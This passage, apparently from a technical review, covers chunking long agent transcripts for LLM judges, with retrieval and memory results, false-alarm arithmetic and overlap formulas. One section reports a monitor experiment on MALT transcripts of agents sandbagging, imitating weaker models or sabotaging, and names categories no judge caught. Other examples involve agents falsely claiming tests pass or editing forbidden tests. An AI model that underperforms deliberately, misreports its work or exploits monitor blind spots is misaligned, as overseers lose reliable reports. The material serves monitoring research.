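| Late chunking | 50.54 | 48.00 | 48.36 | 94.00 | 88.79 | 89.11 |
| Semantic chunking | 48.00 | 52.36 | 46.91 | 93.51 | 93.10 | 91.39 |
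| Summary only | 51.82 | 46.36 | 46.73 | 92.86 | 87.61 | 88.67 |

Semantic chunking had lower recall than plain token windows in every column. At 10,000 documents it was also behind in all six columns, but by less than 3 points. In significance tests between every pair of methods, corrected for the number of pairs, semantic chunking rarely beat a simpler method. No method was best in every setting, but adding a title or a summary often improved scores on a second measure, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.

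Semantic chunking also took much longer than cutting token windows, because it has to embed the sentences before forming any chunks. Methods that need a language model to write text can be slower still. If the model generates 100 tokens per second, adding a note to every chunk takes almost 11 hours for 10,000 documents, or 0.26 documents per second. Caspari and colleagues recommend token windows as the default for most large collections.

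They also acknowledge that they used fixed settings instead of tuning each method, so their results may understate how well some methods can perform. For semantic chunking, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile. In the usual form of this rule, described in *SKETCH* (2024), the splitter cuts at the 5% of gaps with the largest change in meaning, regardless of how many topics the document covers.

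Chunk size may also explain part of the gap. The paper doesn't report how long the semantic chunks were, and the rule can produce very uneven ones. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), semantic chunking split the same documents into 10,685 chunks, compared with 4,014 for fixed-size chunking and 911 for a method that followed the documents' own structure. Because the semantic chunks were shorter on average, comparing them with the fixed-size chunks doesn't isolate the effect of where the cuts fall.

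When chunk lengths are closer, the differences can be too small to measure. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) compares fixed windows with recursive chunking, which prefers to cut at paragraph breaks. Fixed windows retrieved 96.7% of the evidence in English articles and recursive chunking 96.8%. In Chinese articles, the figures were 97.4% and 98.3%. These two methods and a third each retrieved all the evidence in the same 105 of 116 articles, so only 11 articles could show a difference. The intervals around these results are too wide to establish that the methods are equally good.

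### Topic segments in conversation memory

The best result for semantic boundaries comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*. Their system stores facts from long conversations so that an agent can answer questions about them later. It works in four steps:

1. Collect exchanges, each consisting of a user message and the reply, until the topic changes or the segment gets too long.
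2. Have a language model read the finished segment and write records that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns and dates in place of "next Monday".
3. Pass short notes about names and references to the model when it reads the next segment.
4. When a question arrives, search the records and the original conversation for evidence, and have the model answer from that.

The system detects a change of topic by comparing each new exchange with the average of the current segment and with the exchange just before it. It subtracts the higher of the two similarities from 1 to get a "surprise" score. For example, similarities of 0.55 and 0.70 give a surprise of 0.30. The system combines this score with the loss of coherence from adding the exchange and with the length of the segment. The target length is about 600 tokens, and no segment exceeds 900 tokens or ten exchanges.

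To test the boundaries, the researchers replaced this detector with fixed windows of about 600 tokens and at most ten exchanges. They ran GPT-4.1 mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark with ten conversations of about 16,000 tokens each. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Type of question | Questions | Semantic segments | Fixed windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs one fact | 841 | 93.34 | 90.49 |
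| Combines several facts | 282 | 87.23 | 74.82 |
| Involves dates or order | 321 | 86.60 | 75.70 |
| Open-ended | 96 | 67.71 | 56.25 |
| All | 1,540 | 89.22 | 82.40 |

Fixed windows lowered the overall score by 6.8 points, or 105 questions. The drop was under 3 points on questions about a single fact and more than 10 on the other three types. This pattern would make sense if cuts separate statements that depend on each other. For example, a user might say "I start at the clinic on Monday" and three exchanges later add "they've moved it back a week". If a window ends between the two, the model may record that something moved back a week, but not that it was the start date.

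Boundary placement probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Fixed windows used 14% fewer tokens to build the memory, which suggests fewer, longer segments, since every call repeats the same instructions. Also, all 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Memory Construction and Retrieval for Personalized Conversational Agents*, compared topic segments with single turns and whole chat sessions, neither of which needs topic detection. Their system, SeCom, retrieves the most relevant units, GPT-3.5 answers from them, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers tried searching with BM25, which matches words, and with MPNet, which compares embeddings. They also tried three models for finding the segments.

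| Unit of memory | LoCoMo, BM25 | LoCoMo, MPNet | Long-MT-Bench+, BM25 | Long-MT-Bench+, MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 65.58 | 57.99 | 82.85 | 84.91 |
| Session | 63.16 | 51.18 | 81.27 | 73.38 |
| Segment, found by GPT-4 | 71.57 | 69.33 | 86.67 | 88.81 |
| Segment, found by Mistral-7B | – | 66.37 | – | 86.32 |
| Segment, found by RoBERTa | – | 61.84 | – | 81.52 |

Segments found by GPT-4 beat turns and sessions in all four columns. With RoBERTa, a much smaller model, segments still beat turns on LoCoMo but scored 3.4 points lower on Long-MT-Bench+. Poor semantic boundaries can therefore be worse than the turn boundaries already in the log. Changing the search method from MPNet to BM25 raised the score for single turns on LoCoMo by 7.6 points, more than the 6.0 points that GPT-4's segments added over turns with BM25.

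The table supports topic segments over single turns and whole sessions, but it doesn't compare them with fixed token windows of a similar length.

### Checking documents and code

Compliance checking is closer to judging because the model has to decide whether something is wrong. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) asked models questions such as whether a company assigns staff to respond to security incidents. The system retrieved the most relevant chunks from 45 company documents, and the model answered that the company complied, that it didn't, or that there was no evidence. The researchers tried several fixed chunk sizes and Meta-chunking, which groups logically connected sentences, such as a cause and its effect.

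They concluded that Meta-chunking was precise but missed too much, because the model often reported no evidence when the documents contained some. They dropped it from later experiments because it took far longer than fixed chunking. The scores for detecting non-compliance, which is the task most like finding faults in a transcript, are less one-sided. These are F1 scores out of 100, with five chunks retrieved per question:

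| Chunks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 800 characters | 13 | 24 | 27 | 16 |
| Fixed, 1,600 characters | 10 | 35 | 30 | 16 |
| Fixed, 3,000 characters | 14 | 44 | 5 | 9 |
| Meta-chunking | 17 | 36 | 18 | 32 |

Meta-chunking did best with two of the models, and a fixed size did best with the other two. None of these differences is firm. The published recall percentages imply only about 40 non-compliant cases, of which GPT-4 found about 12 with the largest fixed chunks and nine with Meta-chunking. The amount of text also varied: five chunks of 3,000 characters contain almost four times as much as five of 800.

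Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, had models read every chunk, as a judge would, whereas the model in CTRAG never sees most of the chunks. The models had to point to the dangerous lines in 794 source-code files, each with one known security flaw, which belonged to one of three common types. They tended to miss flaws near the end of long files, so the researchers split the files into blocks of whole lines, with limits of 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters, and sent each block to the model separately.

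Recall rose by more than 37% on average at the best input size for each model and type of flaw. For example, GPT-4o found 65% of the SQL injection flaws, up from about 51% with whole files. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of four sizes using the same files they used to measure recall. They did not test semantic boundaries.

Precision fell, partly because the model was now given many harmless blocks and could raise a false alarm on each one. Sovrano and colleagues traced most of the false alarms to missing context. For example, all the models flagged a line that inserted a user's input into a database query, although code outside the block had already made the input safe. The researchers suggest that each block include the code that defines and changes its variables, but they don't test this.

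Other studies of code found that more text can help. In *SoK* (2025), which examines security problems in AI coding tools, models detected flaws better in longer functions, and the position of the flaw had no clear effect. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (2025) compares inputs of one function, several functions and several files. Larger inputs often improved detection, though this depended on the model. Perhaps the extra code in these tests was often relevant to the flaw, while much of a long file is not. If so, a chunk should contain the text needed to interpret a suspicious line and as little else as possible. Semantic boundaries are meant to achieve this, but none of these studies tested them.

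### Why the results differ

The document search and conversation memory experiments measure different things. Caspari and colleagues counted a search as successful if it found the right document, regardless of which chunk matched. A chunk with only half of the answer can get full credit, so keeping related sentences together does little to raise the score. In the memory experiment, the model has to extract facts from each segment, and a badly placed cut can leave a fact incomplete.

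The texts also differ in how much they rely on earlier context. A web page or encyclopedia article usually stays on one subject and names it repeatedly, so an arbitrary 512-token piece is often understandable. People in conversation say "it" and "they" and refer to things from several messages before. Agent transcripts are similar, since a statement like "All tests pass" is hard to interpret without the test run it refers to.

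Tuning is another difference, though the threshold seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues varied theirs from 0.30 to 0.70, accuracy stayed between 88.18% and 89.22%, and even the worst setting was 5.8 points better than fixed windows. But they tested the thresholds on the same questions as the main result and left the length limits unchanged. Those limits prevent the very short and very long chunks that a percentile rule alone can produce, and may be a large part of why the system works.

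Who ran the tests also matters, because a designer has more reason to tune the new method well than to tune the baseline. Li and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both evaluated semantic segments inside systems they had designed around those segments, while Caspari and colleagues compared existing methods with one another.

### What carries over to a judge that reads every chunk

A retrieval system can fail because it never picks the right chunk, or because the chunk it picks lacks something the model needs. If one chunk contains the issue, the chance of finding it is roughly

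P(found) = P(model reads the chunk) × P(model recognises the issue, given what the chunk contains).

For a judge that reads every chunk, the first factor is 1, so apart from any effect of chunk length, boundaries can affect the verdict only by changing what each chunk contains.

Most of the case against semantic chunking in document search therefore doesn't apply to judging. With Gemma and 1 million CoRE documents, semantic chunking had a recall of 48.00 because the other relevant documents didn't rank in the top 100, but a judge that reads a transcript in chunks doesn't depend on such a ranking. The experiment measures the first factor almost exclusively, so neither this result nor the recall of 57.09 for token windows shows which method suits judges better.

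The finding about compute applies only partly to judging. Embedding every sentence adds a lot of compute to search, which otherwise needs little, but it adds little compared with having a language model read the entire transcript to judge it. Using a language model to choose the boundaries takes more compute, because it has to read all 200,000 tokens of the date-parsing run before the judge does. This doubles the input for one question, but adds only about 10% if the evaluator saves the cuts and asks ten questions in separate passes.

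Roman and colleagues' final system treats "no evidence" as non-compliance, because a company that complied would presumably have said so in its documents. This rule greatly improved the detection of non-compliance, but it would fail with a judge that reads a transcript in chunks. If the judge looks for proof that the agent ran the tests, most chunks will contain none because the tests ran elsewhere in the transcript. A reducer that counted each of those chunks as a failure would flag almost every transcript.

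The false alarms in code apply best to agent transcripts, because the models read every block. Suppose the user in the date-parsing run gives the agent permission halfway through to edit one test file, and the agent edits it 15,000 tokens later. A judge that has a copy of the original ban but not the later permission would report a violation. Cutting between subtasks would prevent this only if the permission and the edit are in the same subtask and that subtask fits in one chunk.

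More chunks also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of clean chunks and the errors are independent, a clean transcript in ten chunks has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. In the oil and gas documents, semantic splitting produced 2.7 times as many chunks as fixed splitting. At that ratio, the same transcript would have 27 chunks and a 42% chance of a false alarm. A semantic splitter for judges therefore needs a minimum chunk length.

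The gain in conversation memory is harder to apply to transcript judging. As in chunked judging, the memory system has a language model read each segment once and in order. But its segments are about 600 tokens long, and a whole LoCoMo conversation would fit in one 20,000-token chunk. At 600 tokens per chunk, the date-parsing run would have more than 330 cuts instead of nine.

Longer chunks split fewer issues, which leaves less room for better boundaries to help. Windows of 20,000 tokens would split only 7.5% of issues that span 1,500 tokens, the length of a typical call-result pair, and even perfect boundaries could help only with those. The potential gain is much larger when the judge needs to see a whole phase of work. The median phase in Wei's coding runs was about 8,900 tokens, and the same windows would split about 45% of phases that long. Semantic boundaries are therefore most promising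 for questions about a whole piece of work, such as whether the agent investigated a bug properly, and least promising for issues that span two or three messages.

Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the notes passed between segments matter about as much as the boundaries. When they kept the semantic segments but removed the notes, accuracy fell to 81.56%, slightly below the 82.40% for fixed windows. An evaluator could give a judge such notes with any kind of boundary. In the date-parsing run, a one-line note that the user had allowed the edit would prevent the false alarm wherever the transcript was cut.

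## How long a chunk should be, and what no boundary keeps together

Notes are useful because some of the evidence is always in another chunk. Longer chunks keep more of the evidence together, but the judge can overlook it more easily because there is more text to read.

### Chunks of 20 messages on METR's transcripts

The most direct test of chunked judging is an experiment from August 2026. It used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Of these, 293 were benign and 260 were labelled for some form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript for deception from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages, where the highest chunk score became the transcript's final score. The threshold for a flag was 50.

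| Behaviour | Share of whole-transcript misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the task | about 93% |
| Imitating a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refusing | about 45% |
| Sabotage | slight gain |
| Reasoning about unexpected aspects of the task (53 runs) | none |
| Giving up with resources left (17 runs) | none |

Neither method caught any of the 70 runs in the last two rows. Chunking did better overall, and whole-transcript judging was ahead on only one transcript. The judge's context window holds 1 million tokens, several times the length of any transcript. The experimenters suggest that the signs of some behaviours are concentrated in a few messages and diluted by the rest of a long transcript, but they did not measure this.

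The result has several limits. GPT-4.1 mini is small, and old by late 2026, and the experimenters tried only one chunk size and one way of combining scores, in a project of about 30 hours. Most of the agents had also been told to misbehave, which may make the signs of misbehavior more obvious than usual.

Cutting every 20 messages can also separate a tool call from its result. If calls and results strictly alternate, either every cut in a transcript splits a pair or none does, because 20 is even. If two messages come before the first call, message 20 is a result and all the pairs stay whole, but if only one does, message 20 is a call and every cut splits a pair. The experimenters removed the first message of each transcript, which would turn one case into the other. Chunking still helped, but we can't tell from the experiment whether cutting at safe split points would have helped more.

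### Other evidence on long input

Newer models have the same weakness to some degree. Researchers reported in May 2026 that frontier models used as classifiers miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports a similar problem in search agents with windows of about 200,000 tokens or more, which often give up or answer uncertainly long before the window is full.

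Judging a log in small steps doesn't always help. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three ways of finding the mistake that made a multi-agent run fail. All three became less accurate as the log got longer, and accuracy fell most sharply for the judge that went through the log step by step. If such a judge stops at the first step it flags, a longer log gives it more chances to stop too early.

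The accuracy of whole-transcript judging also depends on how much the judge reasons. In the OSWorld-Pro study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on subgoals fell from 94.1% at the highest reasoning setting to 83.8% without reasoning, on the same input. If a judge makes errors on long input, an evaluator could therefore try more reasoning before trying shorter chunks.

Some tests make short chunks look better than they are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark in which the judge must find the faulty step in a failed run. A simple statistical classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty step in all 311 runs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another. A judge could therefore do just as well on these runs without comparing steps. Part of MALT may have the same weakness, because its label for imitating a weaker model covers agents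 that also reason about doing so, and that reasoning might reveal the imitation within a single chunk.

### Evidence spread over the run

A better boundary rule can keep nearby passages together more often, but no rule can keep two passages in one chunk if they are further apart than the maximum chunk length.

Splitting the date-parsing run into 20,000-token chunks could cause three such problems. The agent might edit a test 150,000 tokens after the user forbade it, so the judge who sees the edit would not see the ban. The agent might rerun a failing command without changes twice in each of the ten chunks, so each judge would see two ordinary-looking reruns instead of all 20. Or the evaluator might ask how many files the agent changed, and no single chunk would contain the answer.

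Copying the ban into every chunk solves the first problem, but the other two need a different reducer. If the reducer flags a transcript only when at least one judge answers "yes", it will miss excessive retries spread over ten chunks, because each judge sees only two, which look harmless on their own. Each judge could instead list the retries it found, with message numbers, and a program could count them. To count changed files, the program would combine the ten judges' lists of file names and remove repeats, since the agent may have edited the same file in several chunks.

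Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, measured how poorly models answer such questions when they see only part of a transcript. They asked models 70 questions about 12 real agent transcripts, with a median length of about 6 million tokens. One version of the input was the last 100,000 characters of the transcript, about 1% of a typical one. Another was a short summary of the run's state, compiled by a program, with counts, file names and recent events. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 with the end of the transcript and 0.87 with the summary.

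The summary helped more on some questions than others. Given the end of the transcript, the model scored 0.83 on identifying the user's latest request but only 0.13 on listing the files the agent had touched. Given the summary, it scored 1.0 on both. A condensed log of the whole run, cut to the same 100,000 characters, raised the file score to 0.71 but left the score for counting turns at zero. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions together with the summary, so the result doesn't show how well the summary would work for other questions. They also did not test judging every chunk and combining the answers.

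Having all the evidence in one input isn't always enough either. In another of their experiments, an agent read 120 files in sequence, each with a number, and had to report the sum. With its full history in context, it succeeded in 8 of 30 runs. It succeeded in all 30 runs when told to keep a note at every step, and again when a program computed a running total. In a smaller test, where the agent saw all the numbers but no total, it succeeded in 4 of 10 runs. The model's extended reasoning was off, and the task was to act rather than judge. Still, an evaluator who needs a count should have a program compute it, even if the whole transcript fits in the judge's window.

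### Judges that read notes on every step

Some evidence has to be interpreted, not just counted. One solution is to have a final judge read notes on all the pieces. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate phones. For every step, a model receives the task, the action and a screenshot from before the action, and writes notes on what is relevant. The final judge reads all the notes with the last screenshot and decides whether the agent completed the task. In one case, the agent opened only one of the two articles it was asked to open. The final judge noticed this from the notes, while a competing method passed the run.

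On 62 runs, this method was more accurate than a single call that read the raw screenshots and actions. With Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 83.9%, or 16 more correct verdicts. The single call had wrongly passed 26 of the 38 failed runs. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.6%, or one more correct verdict. Splitting the work seems to help most when the judge handles long input badly, so the gains in the MALT experiment might also shrink with a stronger model.

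Reading the whole log and reading single steps can also produce different kinds of answer. In five of six comparisons reported in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), judges that read the whole log at once named the responsible agent more often than judges that read it step by step. But GPT-4o, reading whole logs from one group of systems, named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in only 6.9%. An evaluator who reads only the verdict might not notice that the judge got the reason wrong.

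A judge with access to the whole record may also stop searching too soon. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, gave judges tools for searching the records of 50 failed runs, with a median size of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the cause with an F1 score of 0.471 on its first attempt. Asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479, while asking it to look for evidence it had not examined raised it to 0.608. Either instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.356 to 0.569. On much shorter records, the extra rounds often turned correct answers into wrong ones. Chunking has an advantage here because each part of the transcript is read by some judge, though possibly no judge connects the parts.

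### Choosing a length for the question

The best chunk size in document search also depends on the question. In *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, Stepanyan and McDermott (2026) cut medical texts into chunks of 64 to 2,048 tokens and had a language model compare the passages that each size retrieved. Averaged over 250 queries, the sizes were almost equal, with win rates between 48.4% and 51.6%. But results for exam questions were best at 128 tokens and got worse with longer chunks, while results for scientific queries kept improving up to 2,048.

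These lengths are far too short for agent transcripts, and the experiment measured search rather than judging. But in judging too, an average across question types can make chunk length look unimportant when it matters for each type, so an evaluator should test chunk lengths separately for each question in the rubric.

The amount of text a question needs can be a starting point for choosing chunk length. In the runs from OSWorld-Pro, agents spent an average of 6.2 steps on a subgoal they completed and 18.8 on one that was impossible in that environment. Dividing the average input of about 145,000 tokens by the average number of steps gives roughly 2,600 tokens per step, so a completed subgoal took about 16,000 tokens on average and an impossible one about 49,000. A 20,000-token chunk could hold the average completed subgoal if the cuts fell in the right places, but it would be too short for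 the average impossible one.

Even the judges that saw entire runs did much worse at judging whether a subgoal was possible. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 61.9 on this question, compared with 91.6 for a human. On each step's contribution to the subgoal, it scored 74.7, compared with 94.1 for a human. Wang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective, since a menu option may look missing until the agent finds it. Longer chunks would not remove that difficulty.

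### How false alarms add up

Suppose one flagged chunk is enough to flag a transcript, and the judge wrongly flags each clean chunk with probability f, independently of the others. All n chunks of a clean transcript pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False-alarm rate per chunk | 10 chunks | 40 chunks | 100 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
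| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 55.4% | 86.7% |

To keep the false-positive rate for the whole transcript at 5%, the judge can wrongly flag about 0.5% of chunks if the transcript has ten chunks, but only 0.13% if it has 40.

Errors within a transcript may not be independent. If an unusual instruction appears in every chunk and the judge misreads it the same way each time, every chunk gets a false alarm and the total false-alarm rate stays close to f. The rate per chunk may also fall as chunks get shorter, since there is less text to misread. If it fell in proportion to chunk length, the number of chunks would hardly matter. But short chunks also lack context, and missing context caused most of the false alarms in Sovrano and colleagues' study of code.

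Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula, with two detectors in place of many chunks. Their precision and recall figures imply that, on 102 safe phone runs, a set of fixed rules raised 42 false alarms and a Qwen judge raised 12. A system that flagged a run if either detector did raised 48, and about 49 would be expected if the two detectors' errors were independent. The combined system also found 69 of the 102 unsafe runs, compared with 25 for the judge alone. Repeated calls to a single judge probably share more errors than a judge and a set of rules do.

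In the MALT experiment, chunked judging raised no false alarms on the 293 benign transcripts, but this doesn't establish a rate of zero. Mohammadi found no false alarms in 100 clean runs and reports a 95% confidence interval that extends to 3.6%. The same calculation for 293 transcripts gives an upper limit of about 1.25% per transcript. If those transcripts averaged five chunks, the rate per chunk could be as high as 0.25%, and at that rate a 40-chunk transcript would have an almost 10% chance of a false alarm. The judge may also have avoided false alarms by flagging very little, since it missed all 70 runs in two categories.

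An evaluator could require two flagged chunks instead of one before flagging a transcript. With 40 chunks and a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk, this lowers the false-alarm rate per transcript from 33% to about 6%, but it would dismiss a false claim that appears only once. Sending every flagged chunk and its surrounding text to a second judge would keep those findings. If the second judge upheld one false alarm in five, the rate per transcript would be about 8%. This would add few calls, because a clean 40-chunk transcript averages 0.4 false alarms.

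### What to send with every chunk

Every chunk should include the task statement and standing rules in their original words. If the user changes a rule, later chunks should also include the change and the number of the message where the user made it. The prompt should also state which chunk the judge is reading and how many there are.

Earlier events are harder to include because they have to be shortened. One option is a running summary that each call updates and passes on, as STITCH does in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. Another is a separate note on each chunk, which nobody changes afterwards. If the task and rules take h tokens, the prompt p tokens and each note s tokens, the total input for judging K chunks of an N-token transcript is

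N + K(p + h) + sK(K − 1)/2,

because the second chunk comes with one note, the third with two, and so on. With a 1,000-token prompt, 500 tokens of rules and 150-token notes, the date-parsing run needs about 222,000 tokens of input in ten chunks and 377,000 in 40. Context that adds little to long chunks can therefore nearly double the input for short ones. Writing the notes also takes an extra pass over the transcript, unless each judge writes one as it goes.

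The prompt has to explain how to use the earlier material. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), which checks summaries of dialogues, labels the earlier context and the current text as separate sections. Its prompt tells the judge never to mark a statement as unsupported just because its support is in the earlier section. That instruction would prevent some false alarms on transcripts too. But the prompt also tells the judge to treat all sections as true, which would be a mistake if the notes repeat an agent's claims.

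It is best not to show a judge the verdicts on earlier chunks. In *Counsel* (2026), the judge of each step sees what the agent saw at that point, but not the later steps or the verdicts on earlier ones, so one wrong verdict can't influence the next. A chunk judge could likewise get notes that cover only what happened, not whether the agent behaved well.

### How an error in the notes spreads

A note can leave something out, change it or invent it. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) checks for these errors, which it calls omission, corruption and hallucination, when a model updates its memory after each chunk. Any of them could affect the date-parsing run. For example, if the model that writes the notes relies on message 43, it may record that all tests pass. The judge of the last chunk then compares the agent's final report with the note and finds the false claim supported. Without the note, the judge would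 at least know that it had no evidence for the claim.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how such errors persist. They planted a wrong answer in dialogues with two small models (7 billion parameters each) and tracked its influence on later rounds. The error could persist through the model's stored memory, the user's next question, or both. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the question removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. The error sometimes stayed in memory after it had disappeared from the model's ordinary answers, so an evaluator may miss a bad note if they check only the next verdict.

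A later correction may not help if the evidence is gone. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests this by leading a model to a wrong conclusion, compressing the conversation into a short memory and then pointing out the error without giving the answer. If the memory contains the conclusion but not the evidence, the model has no basis for working out the right one. The note "M42: 3 tests failed" is therefore more useful than "the parser still has problems", and the message number lets an evaluator check it.

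Summaries also tend to lose the small details that matter for repeated errors. In *LazyMem* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model selected the right messages but left out seemingly minor details that later questions needed in combination. It scored 0.67 on questions that span several conversations, compared with 0.93 for a 32-billion-parameter model. A strict length limit can do similar damage. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp limited their agent's running summary to about 400 words, the agent failed all six runs on the adding task with 30 or 60 files. Without the limit, it succeeded in seven of ten runs.

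Keeping the original text avoids these losses where there is room for it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that unedited chunks of long conversations led to better answers than extracted notes in all 14 combinations of benchmark and judge. The evaluator could copy the most important results in a transcript word for word and use notes for the rest.

Rewriting a summary many times adds further risk. If each update has a 2% chance of losing or distorting a given fact, a fact from the first chunk has a 17% chance of being wrong or missing when the tenth judge reads it, after nine updates. A separate note that nobody rewrites keeps the risk at 2%. For events with a regular format, such as test runs and file edits, a program can write the notes from the log, which prevents invented facts if it parses the log correctly.

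Each note should also include which messages it covers. In five of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's runs, the agent saw the correct running total and then added a number that the total already included. All five runs succeeded after the researchers added a line naming the last file in the total. A judge could likewise count retries twice if a note lists six retries of a command and some of them also appear in the chunk the judge is reading.

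## Overlapping chunks: how much to repeat, and how to count an issue once

Overlap can also lead to an issue being counted twice, because two judges read the same messages and may both report it. It can't distort anything, since it repeats the original text rather than notes on it.

### Window, overlap and stride

Suppose every chunk is w tokens long and begins with the last o tokens of the chunk before it. The distance between the starts of neighbouring chunks, called the stride, is w − o. To cover a transcript of N tokens, the splitter needs

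K = ⌈(N − o) / (w − o)⌉

chunks, and the judges together read N + (K − 1)o tokens of transcript. For the date-parsing run, with N = 200,000, w = 20,000 and o = 2,000, that makes 11 chunks and 220,000 tokens, or 10% more reading than without overlap.

A span of L tokens fits inside a chunk if it starts at one of the chunk's first w − L + 1 tokens. Because a new chunk starts every w − o tokens, L − o − 1 out of every w − o starting positions leave the span without a chunk that holds all of it. For a span longer than o and shorter than w, the probability of being severed is therefore

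P = (L − o − 1) / (w − o) ≈ (L − o) / (w − o).

A span no longer than the overlap is never severed. The table shows the results of both formulas for the date-parsing run with 20,000-token chunks. The last three columns give the probability that a span of each length is severed.

| Overlap (tokens) | Chunks | Extra reading | 1,500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 9,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
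| 1,000 | 11 | 5% | 2.6% | 21.1% | 42.1% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 10% | 0% | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 13 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An overlap of 2,000 tokens keeps every typical call-result pair from being split but does little for a 9,000-token phase of work. Lengthening the chunks to about 23,100 tokens, with no overlap, would lower the risk of splitting that phase just as much. Overlap is therefore best for short evidence and longer chunks for long evidence, as long as the judge can handle them.

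Measurements on Thai legal texts fit this arithmetic. In *NitiBench* (2025), more overlap and longer chunks each improved all three measures of how well the chunks covered the sections of the law. The share of uncovered sections fell from 48.7% to 20.7% when chunk size rose from 212 to 466.

### Repeating tokens, messages or pairs

An overlap measured in tokens usually starts in the middle of a message, so the next chunk opens with text that has no label. Starting the overlap at the beginning of that message fixes this.

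The splitter from VetCoders repeats whole messages instead, two by default. In the date-parsing run, two neighbouring messages are about 1,500 tokens long, and repeating them repairs both kinds of bad cut:

- If a chunk ends with the test command in message 41, the next one starts with messages 40 and 41, followed by the failures in message 42.
- If a chunk ends with the failures, the next one starts with messages 41 and 42, followed by the false claim in message 43.

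In both cases, one judge sees the command, the failures and the claim together. A splitter that cuts only at safe split points could still separate the failures from the claim. Repeating one completed pair at every cut prevents that and adds about 7% to the amount of text the judges read.

Messages vary too much in length for repeating a fixed number of them to work everywhere. And if the agent made six calls at once, repeating the last two messages would include two results but not the message that made the calls.

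A more reliable rule is to repeat completed pairs of tool calls and results, up to a length limit. The splitter could go back one pair at a time until it has at least 1,500 tokens, without going over 5,000. If the last pair alone exceeds 5,000, the splitter could copy the call and only the beginning and end of the result, and mark where it left text out.

### Overlap in document search

Researchers have tested overlap mainly in document search. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, from October 2026, compared non-overlapping 304-token windows with windows that share 32 or 64 tokens (about 10% or 20%) with the previous one. With overlap, the system had to embed 10–26% more text and retrieved less of the evidence in English articles.

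| Shared tokens | Change in recall, English | 95% interval | Change in recall, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −3.0 points | −7.8 to +0.7 | −0.9 points |
| 64 | −3.9 points | −7.2 to −1.1 | 0.0 points |

The interval for the smaller overlap in English includes zero, so that drop may be chance. The researchers consider the results consistent with repeated text using up the retrieval budget. Their system took the highest-ranked chunks up to a limit of 2,048 tokens, which is enough for six full windows. Six windows with no overlap contain 1,824 tokens of unrepeated text, but six consecutive windows contain only 1,504 if each shares 64 tokens with the next. Neighbouring chunks may also rank close together because they share text, and the second one can then push out a chunk with other evidence.

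A judge that reads every chunk has no such budget, so the drop in recall doesn't suggest that it would miss more issues. But overlap gives the judge more to read, so an evaluator with a fixed amount of compute could judge about 9% fewer transcripts with a 10% overlap.

Other retrieval experiments disagree about whether overlap helps:

- On Indian government regulations, *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that sharing 32 tokens was better than sharing none or 64 at every chunk size. With 256-token chunks, recall was about 0.90, compared with 0.87 without overlap.
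- *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) found no measurable gain and recommends zero overlap, because an overlap of 20% produces 1.25 times as many chunks.
- In chemistry texts, *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found the effect "generally neutral to negative".
- *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) combined evidence from 1,024-token chunks to search long documents. The average score was 81.92 without overlap, 70.79 with 256 shared tokens and 80.78 with 512.

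The last result is odd, because doubling the overlap recovered most of the loss. Much of the swing came from one test on long texts, where the score fell from 90.0 to 46.7 and then rose to 94.0. The cuts at 256 tokens may have happened to land in bad places for that test. None of these experiments shows whether a judge benefits from seeing both sides of a cut.

### How one issue becomes two findings

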